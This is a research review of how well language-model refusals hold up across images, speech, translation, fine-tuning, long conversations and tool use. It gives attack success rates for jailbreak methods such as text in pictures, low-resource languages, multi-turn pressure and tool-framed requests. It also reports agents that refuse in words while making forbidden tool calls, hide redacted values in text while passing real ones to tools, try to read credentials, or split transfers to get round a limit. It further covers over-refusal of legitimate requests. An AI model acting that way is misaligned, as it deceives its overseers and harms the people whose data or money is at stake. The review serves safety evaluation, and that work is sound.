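| Model | Typed text | One picture | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
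| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

On average, the success rate rises from about 4% for typed text to 20% for one picture and 25% for several. The paper reports averages of 16.4% for one picture and 28.4% for several, but these also include versions with coloured backgrounds and versions that the model had to decode, so they measure more than the switch from text to images.

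GPT-4o mini was safer with pictures than with text, while Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers 72% of the time when each request was written in a single picture. Putting a coloured background behind the words lowered Gemini's rate to 28%. Because the background had such a large effect, Gemini's result may not hold for other kinds of image.

One experiment suggests that GPT-4o could have recognised many of the requests it failed to refuse. The researchers took two kinds of attack that had worked especially well against GPT-4o, had the model rewrite the pictures as a plain English instruction, and checked whether it refused that instruction. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 13% to 17%. The result fits mismatched generalization, since GPT-4o could read the pictures but was more cautious with the same requests in text.

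As with translated requests, a low attack success rate may reflect over-refusal or poor comprehension. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in picture form. Attacks in pictures succeeded 8.6% of the time in Welsh and Tamil, compared with 22.4% in English, but the models' comprehension rate for the Welsh and Tamil pictures was only 2.8%. However, attacks that put Welsh words in a single picture succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with such poor comprehension.

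All six models date from 2024, so the experiment shows that switching from text to images could defeat refusal then, but not how often it does now.

Images can also create risks that have no equivalent in text. In conversations about disordered eating, Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to comment on users' health based on pictures of their bodies. A test that only turns harmful text into pictures would miss this.

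### Speech

A speech model often consists of an existing text model and a component that converts sound into a form the text model can process. The text model has usually had safety training already, and researchers can test whether its refusals carry over to speech by converting written requests to audio with a text-to-speech system. This keeps the words the same, but a synthetic voice may lack the accents, hesitation and background noise of ordinary speech. *SARSteer* (2025) uses this method but adds a typed instruction asking for detailed steps, so part of the request remains text.

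*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares responses to the same prompts in speech and text. Phi4, from Microsoft, gave slightly more toxic responses to speech, while Qwen2, from Alibaba, gave slightly more toxic responses to text. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and a toxicity score may not measure whether a response gives practical help with a crime.

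Some evidence suggests that speech models inherit their refusals from the text models they are built on. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) searches the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) of five speech models for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers removed this direction at different points and measured how far the start of the reply shifted away from refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing it at a layer inside the text model lowered the refusal score by 7.10, compared with only 0.013 when it was removed where the speech component connects to the text model.

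This suggests that safety training on text can also protect against spoken requests, though the protection may be weaker than it is for text. Only three of the five models passed an initial, basic safety check. The harmful and harmless prompts also differed in form, so the direction may partly reflect their wording.

Speech also carries information that a transcript leaves out. A threat may sound alarming on its own but be harmless if background sounds show that it comes from a play. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests for over-refusal by combining harmful-sounding speech with background sounds that make it harmless. Earlier tests of over-refusal in speech used text benchmarks converted to audio, so they could not show whether a model takes such sounds into account.

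### Translating, summarising and classifying harmful text

A model may translate or summarise a hateful message that it would refuse to write. This is often the right behaviour, because a moderator needs to know what a post in another language means, and a court may need a translation of a threat. The user already has the text, so summarising or labelling it usually adds little to the harm it can do.

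But some transformations make a text more dangerous. Translating weapon instructions can give them to people who could not read the original, and polishing propaganda can help it reach a wider audience. Whether the model should refuse therefore depends on both how offensive the input is and what the output would newly allow the user to do.

Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, tested three models on harmful requests to write text, write code, translate and classify. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples, such as 1,000 samples of harmless code. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on that code.

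| Harmful task | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 4% |
| Write code | 12% → 48% | 8% → 16% | 39% → 90% |
| Translate | 92% → 96% | 14% → 14% | 29% → 100% |
| Classify | 52% → 61% | 23% → 41% | 80% → 91% |

The differences between tasks are hard to interpret, partly because the requests were not matched. For some tasks the researchers used collections of hateful and stereotyped statements, and for others they wrote requests for malware and other forbidden content. The judge model also counted any answer as a successful attack, so labelling a statement as hateful counted as much as writing malware, even though a moderator may need that label.

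The changes after fine-tuning are more informative because the prompts and scoring stayed the same. Fine-tuning on harmless code removed most of Llama's refusals to write malicious code but barely affected its refusals to write harmful text, so a developer who retested only text generation would have missed most of the lost refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless translations raised how often Llama produced harmful translations from 29% to 98%, but it made all three models less likely to write harmful code.

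All three models are now old, but developers still have to decide when an ordinary task becomes harmful. Anthropic's 2026 tests of influence operations include tasks such as classifying posts and editing copy, which are harmful in these tests because they serve a deceptive campaign. In another test, a user asked Mythos 5.1 for a novel scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

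Filters can also block legitimate work that involves harmful text. Young and Moody asked their judge models to label malicious-code prompts. The service running one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, rejected 123 of the 6,675 prompts under its content policy. These were probably over-refusals, because the model only had to label the prompts.

### Professional subjects

Professionals also need information that can look dangerous out of context. A toxicologist may ask about lethal doses, and a security analyst may ask how an attack works. If a model refuses fewer requests in these subjects, it may be correctly identifying a legitimate need or failing to detect a harmful purpose.

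In Anthropic's general test of harmful requests without any added instructions, Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help 99.9% of the time for child safety, 99.3% for suicide and self-harm, and 95.7% for disordered eating. Its overall rate was almost two percentage points below that of Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to give a dose for an injection but described in detail how to make an injection safer.

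Anthropic strictly grades replies that give details about drugs, because the same details could help a health worker reduce harm or help someone take a dangerous drug. Many of these replies discouraged drug use. The overall rate rose from 94.7% to 99.5% on the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation. The lower figure therefore reflects both what the model learned in training and the absence of instructions about how to apply it.

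Anthropic bases some of its cybersecurity rules on who is likely to need a particular kind of help. Fable 5.1's safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because this mostly helps defenders. They block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more commonly an offensive technique. Anthropic accepts that this blocks some innocent requests. Fable 5.1 blocks defensive coding less often than Fable 5 does, but more often than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

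Some over-refusal is therefore deliberate. Anthropic says its classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests, as a "safety margin", so that they are less likely to miss harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's blocks in biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used to cause harm. Refusals can therefore fall sharply because of a policy change, without any change in how well the model recognises harm.

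The same question can also be treated differently depending on who asks it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of access. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. If Mythos users have a legitimate need, a lower refusal rate would be intended there, but the same rate could be a failure on Fable.

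A model may answer a specialised request because professionals need the help or because it failed to refuse. Telling these apart requires both harmful and permitted requests from the same subject. Anthropic's Claude Code test includes both, on a small scale. Opus 5 helped with 99.7% of the permitted requests, which suggests that it serves professionals well. But it also failed to refuse 16.4% of requests that violate Anthropic's policy, and professional need doesn't explain those well.

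These results come from general models, and fine-tuning for medicine, law or finance could change how a model refuses. The experiments by Jan and colleagues are a reason to test such models again after fine-tuning, even if the professional training data are harmless. The tests should include the profession's own tasks, since testing text generation alone revealed little of the damage in Llama.

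## Does safe behaviour last through a long conversation?

Many models that refuse a harmful request at first will help with it later in the same conversation. Claude models and GPT-5 have held up better than most open models. It is hard to tell why other models become less safe, because multi-turn tests tend to spread a request over more messages, increase the pressure on the model, and lengthen the conversation all at once. A model might cope with a long conversation but not with a persistent user, and each weakness would need a different fix.

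### The same request in one message or several

Broomfield and colleagues isolated the effect of splitting a request over several messages. They used a language model to produce 4,136 harmful instructions and gave each one to the models being tested, once as a single message and once with the same text divided over several. Every version told the model to reply in a cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil, so the results may not hold for ordinary conversations in English. The table shows attack success rates for one message and then for several.

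| Model | Cipher | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% → 27% | 61% → 30% | 32% → 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% → 40% | 84% → 72% | 33% → 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% → 21% | 11% → 8% | 36% → 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% → 43% | 48% → 14% | 12% → 8% |
| GPT-4 Preview | 42% → 48% | 58% → 4% | 19% → 3% |

In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the model was less safe when it received everything in one message rather than several. Three of the four exceptions involve the cipher. The average attack success rate in the table is 37% for one message and 26% for several.

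The paper's overall averages, given in the first section, are slightly higher for several turns than for one. They also appear in a forerunner, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), so they may come from an earlier set of prompts. That study also found that models differ in which format is riskier. Claude 3 Opus failed mostly over several turns, but every attack that worked on GPT-3.5 over several turns also worked as a single message, and a third worked only as a single message.

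The lower rates over several turns may partly reflect confusion, because replies that fail to decode the request also score zero. When the researchers split the Welsh prompts across turns, GPT-4's rate fell from 58% to 4%, possibly because the model lost track of the task.

*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, and many models then failed more often. *MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, reports that attacks succeeded more often over several turns than in one. Both kinds of attack had the same harmful goals, but a separate tool wrote the single-turn prompts, so the wording also differed. Splitting the same text across turns has no consistent effect. The danger of multi-turn attacks probably comes more from what a user can do with the extra turns, such as building up a false context or responding to a refusal.

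### A user who keeps pushing

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models against a simulated user. A second copy of each model played the user and pursued one harmful goal throughout. A guard model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The longest conversations had 101 messages after the opening request, 51 of them from the tested model.

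| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two thirds and three quarters of each decline came within the first six replies. Safety then fell more slowly, but it kept falling.

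Salmani and Lewis also ran the guard model on the simulated user's messages. These generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the tested model's replies became less safe. The decline therefore cannot be fully explained by requests becoming more openly harmful. But the guard model measures how harmful a message looks, not how much pressure it exerts, and an innocent-looking follow-up question can still serve a harmful goal.

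The share of safe replies can also fall when the model's chance of giving in at each reply stays the same. If a model had a 3% chance of giving in at each reply and never went back to refusing, 22% of conversations would still be safe 50 replies after the first, which matches Llama's final figure on the medical request. But at the sixth reply, 86% would still be safe, compared with 43% for Llama. A small, constant risk could therefore produce Llama's final figure, but not such a fast early decline.

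The experiment used only two harmful requests, so it shows that such declines happen but not how common they are. It also relied on one guard model, which may be more likely to label an ambiguous reply unsafe when the earlier conversation was hostile. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the decline to length, because repetition, earlier replies and the number of turns all increased together.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, also tests models under growing pressure. It ran 22 models through 2,345 three-turn conversations, each leading towards a breach of the Japan Medical Association's guidelines. Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

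Much of this fall comes from the test's design. The conversations start with a harmless question, which almost any model can answer safely, and end with a harmful one. Comparing the first turn with the third therefore cannot show whether the final request would have worked just as well on its own.

Differences between models are easier to interpret, because all of them received the same user messages. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 on every turn, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini stayed between 8 and 9. Three models specialised for medicine fell below 4 by the third turn. Fine-tuning for medicine seems to be part of the cause, since two of these models were built from Qwen3 models and scored lower on average than the originals (4.50 against 5.60 for the smaller, 4.85 against 6.40 for the larger). All six medical models in the study did worse on an equivalent English test, so the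 weakness is not specific to Japanese.

*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on conversations that include an image. The researchers collected 2,000 harmful requests with matching images and built conversations of two, four, six and eight turns around each request. The average attack success rate was 19% for the request alone, 33% over two turns, 44% over four, 45% over six and 49% over eight. GPT-4o's rate rose from 15% to 51%. About four fifths of the average rise came between one turn and four, so the risk did not grow steadily with length.

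The conversations also contain role play and other persuasion that the single requests lack, so the extra turn is not the only cause of the jump from one turn to two. The researchers also rewrote scripted replies that contained refusals, which left the tested model with a history of cooperation. Some of the failures are mild. On medical, legal and financial questions, a reply counted as unsafe if it did not say that it was no substitute for professional advice. This may help explain why every model failed more than 65% of the time on financial advice.

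### Length by itself

Researchers could isolate the effect of length by placing the same harmful request after harmless conversations of different lengths, but none of the studies above reports such a comparison. *SafeMT* includes conversations that open with harmless topics, but its main results combine them with other kinds of attack.

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested how conversation length affects factual accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but did not test refusal. The effect depended on the model and the kind of conversation. In conversations containing misleading material, Qwen2.5 became slightly less accurate as length increased and expressed uncertainty less often. DeepSeek's accuracy did not change significantly under the same conditions, and it expressed uncertainty more often. Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every kind of conversation. Whether length alone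 weakens refusal is still unknown, including for agents, whose long histories consist largely of tool calls.

### Children and people in crisis

A model can also become less safe by refusing more. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had a language model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asks five questions in a row. In one scenario, the child wants to know the meaning of a phrase that older pupils used. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including safe content, age-appropriate language and emotional support.

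Response quality declined over the five turns, most in some Llama models and in small Gemma and Qwen models. This was mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase. Stronger models, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were more stable.

The largest average drop was 0.96 points, but this figure compares the first reply with the worst of the four later ones, which would usually score lower even if quality only fluctuated. The estimated trends across all five turns are better evidence, and they also show a decline. Telling the model that it was talking to a child raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

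Losing support during a long conversation can be especially dangerous for someone who is considering suicide. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intention, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports the admission alongside a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, who say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI's statement did not include failure rates or explain why the safeguards degrade.

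OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT and built a test from long conversations that it expected to cause failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models were more than 95% reliable on this test, and reports that the updated GPT-5 stayed safe for longer when users asked for self-harm instructions. Because the conversations were unusually difficult, the failure rate on this test does not show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

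OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change, called safety summaries. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consider these notes even in a new conversation. The company also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a conversation. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

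In the failure OpenAI described in 2025, the model recognises the danger but later stops acting on it. The summaries in the 2026 work also address a somewhat different failure. They help when a request looks harmless unless the model connects it with something the user wrote earlier.

### Do single-turn scores predict multi-turn safety?

A model's safety on single requests partly predicts its safety in conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations, all written as if by Chinese adolescents. The rank correlation between single-message and conversation scores was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. From single messages to conversations, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, while InternLM2.5-20B fell from first to third and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from third to eighth.

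The two tests contain different scenarios, so some models may have changed rank because of the content rather than the extra turns. With only 100 conversations, some of these changes may also be due to chance.

Many of the conversations require a model to use information from earlier messages. In one, a user admits to borrowing from a classmate and secretly spending family money, and in the next message wants to send a livestreamer more gifts to regain a place on a fan leaderboard. Models did worst when the user first built up a relationship with them and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. The judge model rated the replies as at least partly enabling the risk in 70% of these conversations. This rate may be too high, because the judge was stricter than the human who checked 150 of its scores. They disagreed on 40, and the judge gave the lower score in 38 of those.

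How a model compares with other versions can also differ between single-turn and multi-turn tests. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests, as the previous section showed, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 performed in line with Opus 4.8 over several turns, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been when the aim was to reduce harm. Opus 5 failed less often than Opus 4.8 on a new multi-turn test of election integrity.

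The multi-turn results for suicide and self-harm changed much more. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of cases, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. The summary links this improvement to updated graders that check, for example, whether the model refers users to crisis services, so some of the gain may come from the new scoring. Anthropic runs these tests without the standing instructions used in its products, to see the model's own tendencies.

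These comparisons show whether a new Claude model is safer in conversation than an older one, but not how much less safe either model becomes between the first turn and the last.

### Why safety might decline

A model's earlier replies remain in the text it reads before writing the next one, and Salmani and Lewis suggest that each concession makes another more likely. Zhu and colleagues noticed that models were more prone to give harmful answers after describing a sensitive image themselves. They also cite earlier research from Anthropic, in which harmful answers increased rapidly once a prompt contained enough examples of a model complying. This is the most direct evidence that earlier compliance leads to more, but adding examples also makes the prompt longer, which could explain part of the increase. A cleaner test would keep the user's messages the same and replace the model's earlier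 help with refusals, but neither Salmani and Lewis nor Zhu and colleagues report one.

Safety instructions may also lose influence as more text accumulates around them. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate model to infer what the user wants and remind the main model of the relevant rules. With these reminders, most of the open models they tested became safer, though two Llama models began to refuse too often.

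But a reminder can help even if the model hasn't forgotten anything. Anthropic found that standing safety instructions also improved Opus 5's handling of single requests, where nothing had time to fade. Arif and colleagues' results are some evidence against dilution. If the initial instruction about the child's age had lost influence, its benefit should have shrunk over the conversation, but they found no significant change. However, their conversations had only five turns, and dilution might take much longer.

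Safety training may also contain too few long conversations, which would make the decline a case of mismatched generalization. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a safety training method that uses multi-turn conversations. The method lowered the attack success rate on *SafeMT* at every conversation length tested. This does not prove that a shortage of long conversations caused the decline, since more safety training of any kind might have helped too. Settling this would require training two copies of a model on equal amounts of safety data, one on single requests and the other on long conversations.

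## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse to act when it has tools?

In most direct comparisons, models refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools than when they can only write text, and some small open models with tools refuse almost nothing. Results for the newest models are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 took almost no harmful actions in one test, while GPT-6 models that controlled robot arms refused nothing in another.

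A model with tools can write text for the user or write a tool call, which names a tool and supplies details such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Software around the model, known as a harness, executes the call and returns the result, and the model then writes more text or makes another call. The model and harness together form an agent. Nothing in this loop ensures that the model's calls match its text, so a model can tell the user that it cannot share a patient's records after it has already retrieved them.

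In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. In *SAFEARENA*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) gave web agents 250 harmful tasks on four realistic websites. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of them, but it attempted or completed 68.7% without refusing. Counting only completed tasks would have made many failed attempts look like safe behaviour.

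### Refusing in text while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model's words and actions disagree. They tested six models in six regulated fields, giving each model mock tools and asking for data or actions that the field's rules forbid. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, but two of the seven in each field simply asked. The researchers also varied the standing instructions, the wording of the request, and whether software blocked forbidden calls. Including some legitimate requests as a control, this produced 17,420 usable runs, which they scored with four measures:

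- A run is safe in its tool calls if the model attempts no forbidden call.
- It is safe in its text if the final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools.
- It counts as a "GAP" if the text is safe but the tool calls are not.
- It counts as a "LEAK" if the model makes a forbidden call and personal data appears in its text.

The table shows the results for the forbidden requests, as percentages of runs.

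| Model | No forbidden call: neutral instructions | No forbidden call: safety reminder | No forbidden call: encouraged to use tools | GAP: neutral | LEAK: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 42 |

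The safety reminder in the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools. It raised every model's safe rate, by 15 to 42 percentage points. Even so, in 219 runs with the reminder, the model refused in text but also made a forbidden call. Every model did this at least once.

GPT-5.2's text was the least reliable indicator of its actions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, it refused in 266 final messages, but it had made a forbidden tool call in 211 of those runs (79%). The equivalent figure for Claude was 7%. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its text while passing the real values to a tool.

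Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the tool call as simultaneous, but they scored only the final message, which comes after all the calls. A model might therefore have fetched the data, noticed that it was sensitive, and then declined to pass it on. That is better than leaking it, but the model has still accessed data it should have left alone.

A model can also recognise an attack and go ahead anyway. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved to follow proper security practice, but then tried to read four secret credentials on the grounds that the system's access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Software blocked the calls in this run. Across the benchmark, blocking reduced leaks by 6 to 31 points under neutral instructions, but did not detectably reduce attempts. This is unsurprising, since a model discovers the block only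 after trying a forbidden call, and one attempt is enough for a run to count as unsafe.

Safety also varied by field. Under neutral instructions, the average share of runs without a forbidden call was 56% in employment, 54% in law, 33% in both pharmaceuticals and finance, 21% in computer infrastructure and 20% in education. The paper reports that every model follows this order, but its figures include exceptions, such as GPT-5.2, which was safer in infrastructure (38%) than in finance (26%). Law was the second-safest field on average, yet it accounted for 108 of the 219 mismatches under the safety reminder. Cartagena and Teixeira think that legal language about privilege and confidentiality readily prompts a model to refuse in writing but doesn't stop it from making the call.

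They also suggest a general explanation. Safety training mostly rewards good text, and choosing a tool may be a partly separate decision that the training does not fully influence. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment measured only behaviour.

### Safe, or reluctant to use tools?

Claude's large lead comes mostly from using tools less often. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Overall, 80% of Claude's runs were safe, including those with no tool call, so only about 23% of the runs in which it did call a tool were safe. All six models look similar on this measure, ranging from 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools and is not much better at telling forbidden calls from permitted ones.

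Similarly, encouraging DeepSeek to use tools raised its safe rate from 21% to 50% largely because it then used them less, for unknown reasons. The share of runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the safe rate rose only from 14% to 22%.

However, leaving out the runs without tool calls may be unfair to Claude. A model that properly refuses a harmful request will usually call no tool, so this comparison discards many of the runs in which refusal worked. To distinguish refusal from a general reluctance to use tools, we need to know how readily the model uses them for similar but harmless requests. The benchmark does include legitimate requests, and Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 such runs. But these runs were a check for false alarms, and a model that did nothing would also have passed.

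### From a refusal in chat to an unsafe call

Every run in the GAP benchmark gave the model tools, so the results cannot show whether it would have refused the same request in chat. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison for five open models. Half of their 2,304 prompts are harmful, and the other half are harmless counterparts. The harmful half consists of 384 requests, each in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. A program checks each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as placing a trade without the required approval.

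Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests (75.3%) in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, a transfer failure rate of 51.9%. It also made an unsafe call on 59 of the 95 requests it had not refused in chat (62%), bringing the total to 209. Refusal in chat is therefore a weak predictor of what Qwen will do with tools.

The same calculation for the other models gives the last column of this table.

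| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

All five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat, so some of the caution carries over, but how much depends on the model. Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's transfer failure rate was more than twice Llama's. Llama's figure is uncertain because its baseline rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main results but 61% in a follow-up experiment on 300 of the harmful prompts with tools.

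How often a model uses tools also affects these results. Command R has the lowest transfer failure rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low failure rate therefore reflects both some caution about harmful requests and a general tendency not to use tools.

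Compared with neutral instructions, safety reminders in the standing instructions lowered the transfer failure rate for all five models, including from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the rate for Mistral and Command R, but lowered it for the other three. Adding pressure to the request raised Qwen's rate from 52% to 66% and had little effect on most of the others.

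### Which part of the tool setting weakens refusal?

Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of requests along with the tools, so either change could have affected refusal rates. Rodríguez and colleagues used a stepwise design that is better suited to finding the cause. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test of agents. The table shows refusal rates at each step. At the "Tools visible" step, the models are still instructed to reply in words.

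| Model | Plain chat | Agent wording, no tools | Tools visible | Told to call the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
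| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Instructions that described the model as an agent had little effect on their own, slightly raising refusal in most models. Once the tools were visible, refusal fell below the chat level in all eight models, even though the instructions did not ask for a tool call. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, depending on the model. The share was higher, 35% to 88%, in another version where the general instructions told the model to make tool calls but a further instruction asked for a reply in words. Explicitly telling the model to call the tools then lowered refusal further in every case.

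Refusal in chat poorly predicted refusal with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of requests in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger Llama model kept more of its chat refusals than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen and Gemma models kept fewer than their smaller versions.

One weakness is that the scoring switches from a judge model to a program when the tools are added. The program could miss a harmful answer given in words, so the switch may hide some failures as well as exaggerate others. The further drop after the instruction to act is more reliable, because the program scores the responses both before and after that instruction.

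The format of the tool descriptions may be part of the cause. Developers usually describe tools to a model in a structured format that resembles code. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of one set of harmful requests in chat but 3% as an agent. Pan, Yang and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate the structured format with taking action, and their measurements of activations support this.

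One remedy tested was to have each model judge whether a request was safe before acting on it. In one version of this check, the model saw the usual structured descriptions, and in the other it saw the same information as plain text. The table shows refusal rates on 176 harmful AgentHarm requests.

| Model | No check | Check with structured descriptions | Check with plain-text descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
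| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |

The format made a very large difference for the two small open models and a much smaller one for Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful requests when the descriptions were structured, but it also handled fewer requests correctly overall, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones too. The format may therefore explain much of the problem in small models but little of it in more capable ones.

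Like attack success rates, refusal rates are hard to compare between studies, even when the requests come from the same benchmark. Qwen3-8B refused 11.3% of AgentHarm requests as an agent in this study and 53.7% in the study by Rodríguez and colleagues, who used different instructions and left out requests that hint at a particular tool.

Wording a harmful request as a series of tool operations can also make a model less likely to refuse it. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that states a harmful aim directly and one that expresses the same aim as tool operations. When the instructions cast the model as an agent, the tool-operation prompts lowered the refusal rate from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge model rated the two prompts as having the same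 meaning in nearly all the pairs.

The effect depended on the kind of harm. Models complied with more than half of the requests for fraud and discrimination that took the form of tool operations, but still refused most requests for hate speech. A fraud can consist of steps that each look like routine office work, such as looking up an account and sending a payment. Hate speech is hard to disguise this way because the text is offensive regardless of which tool is used to publish it.

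### Harm during ordinary work

Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for, as in Anthropic's blackmail tests. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) give more mundane examples in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to avoid the limit, then ran 1,500 tests on two open models. In one example, a model asked to transfer $2,000 refused in chat, citing the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had tools.

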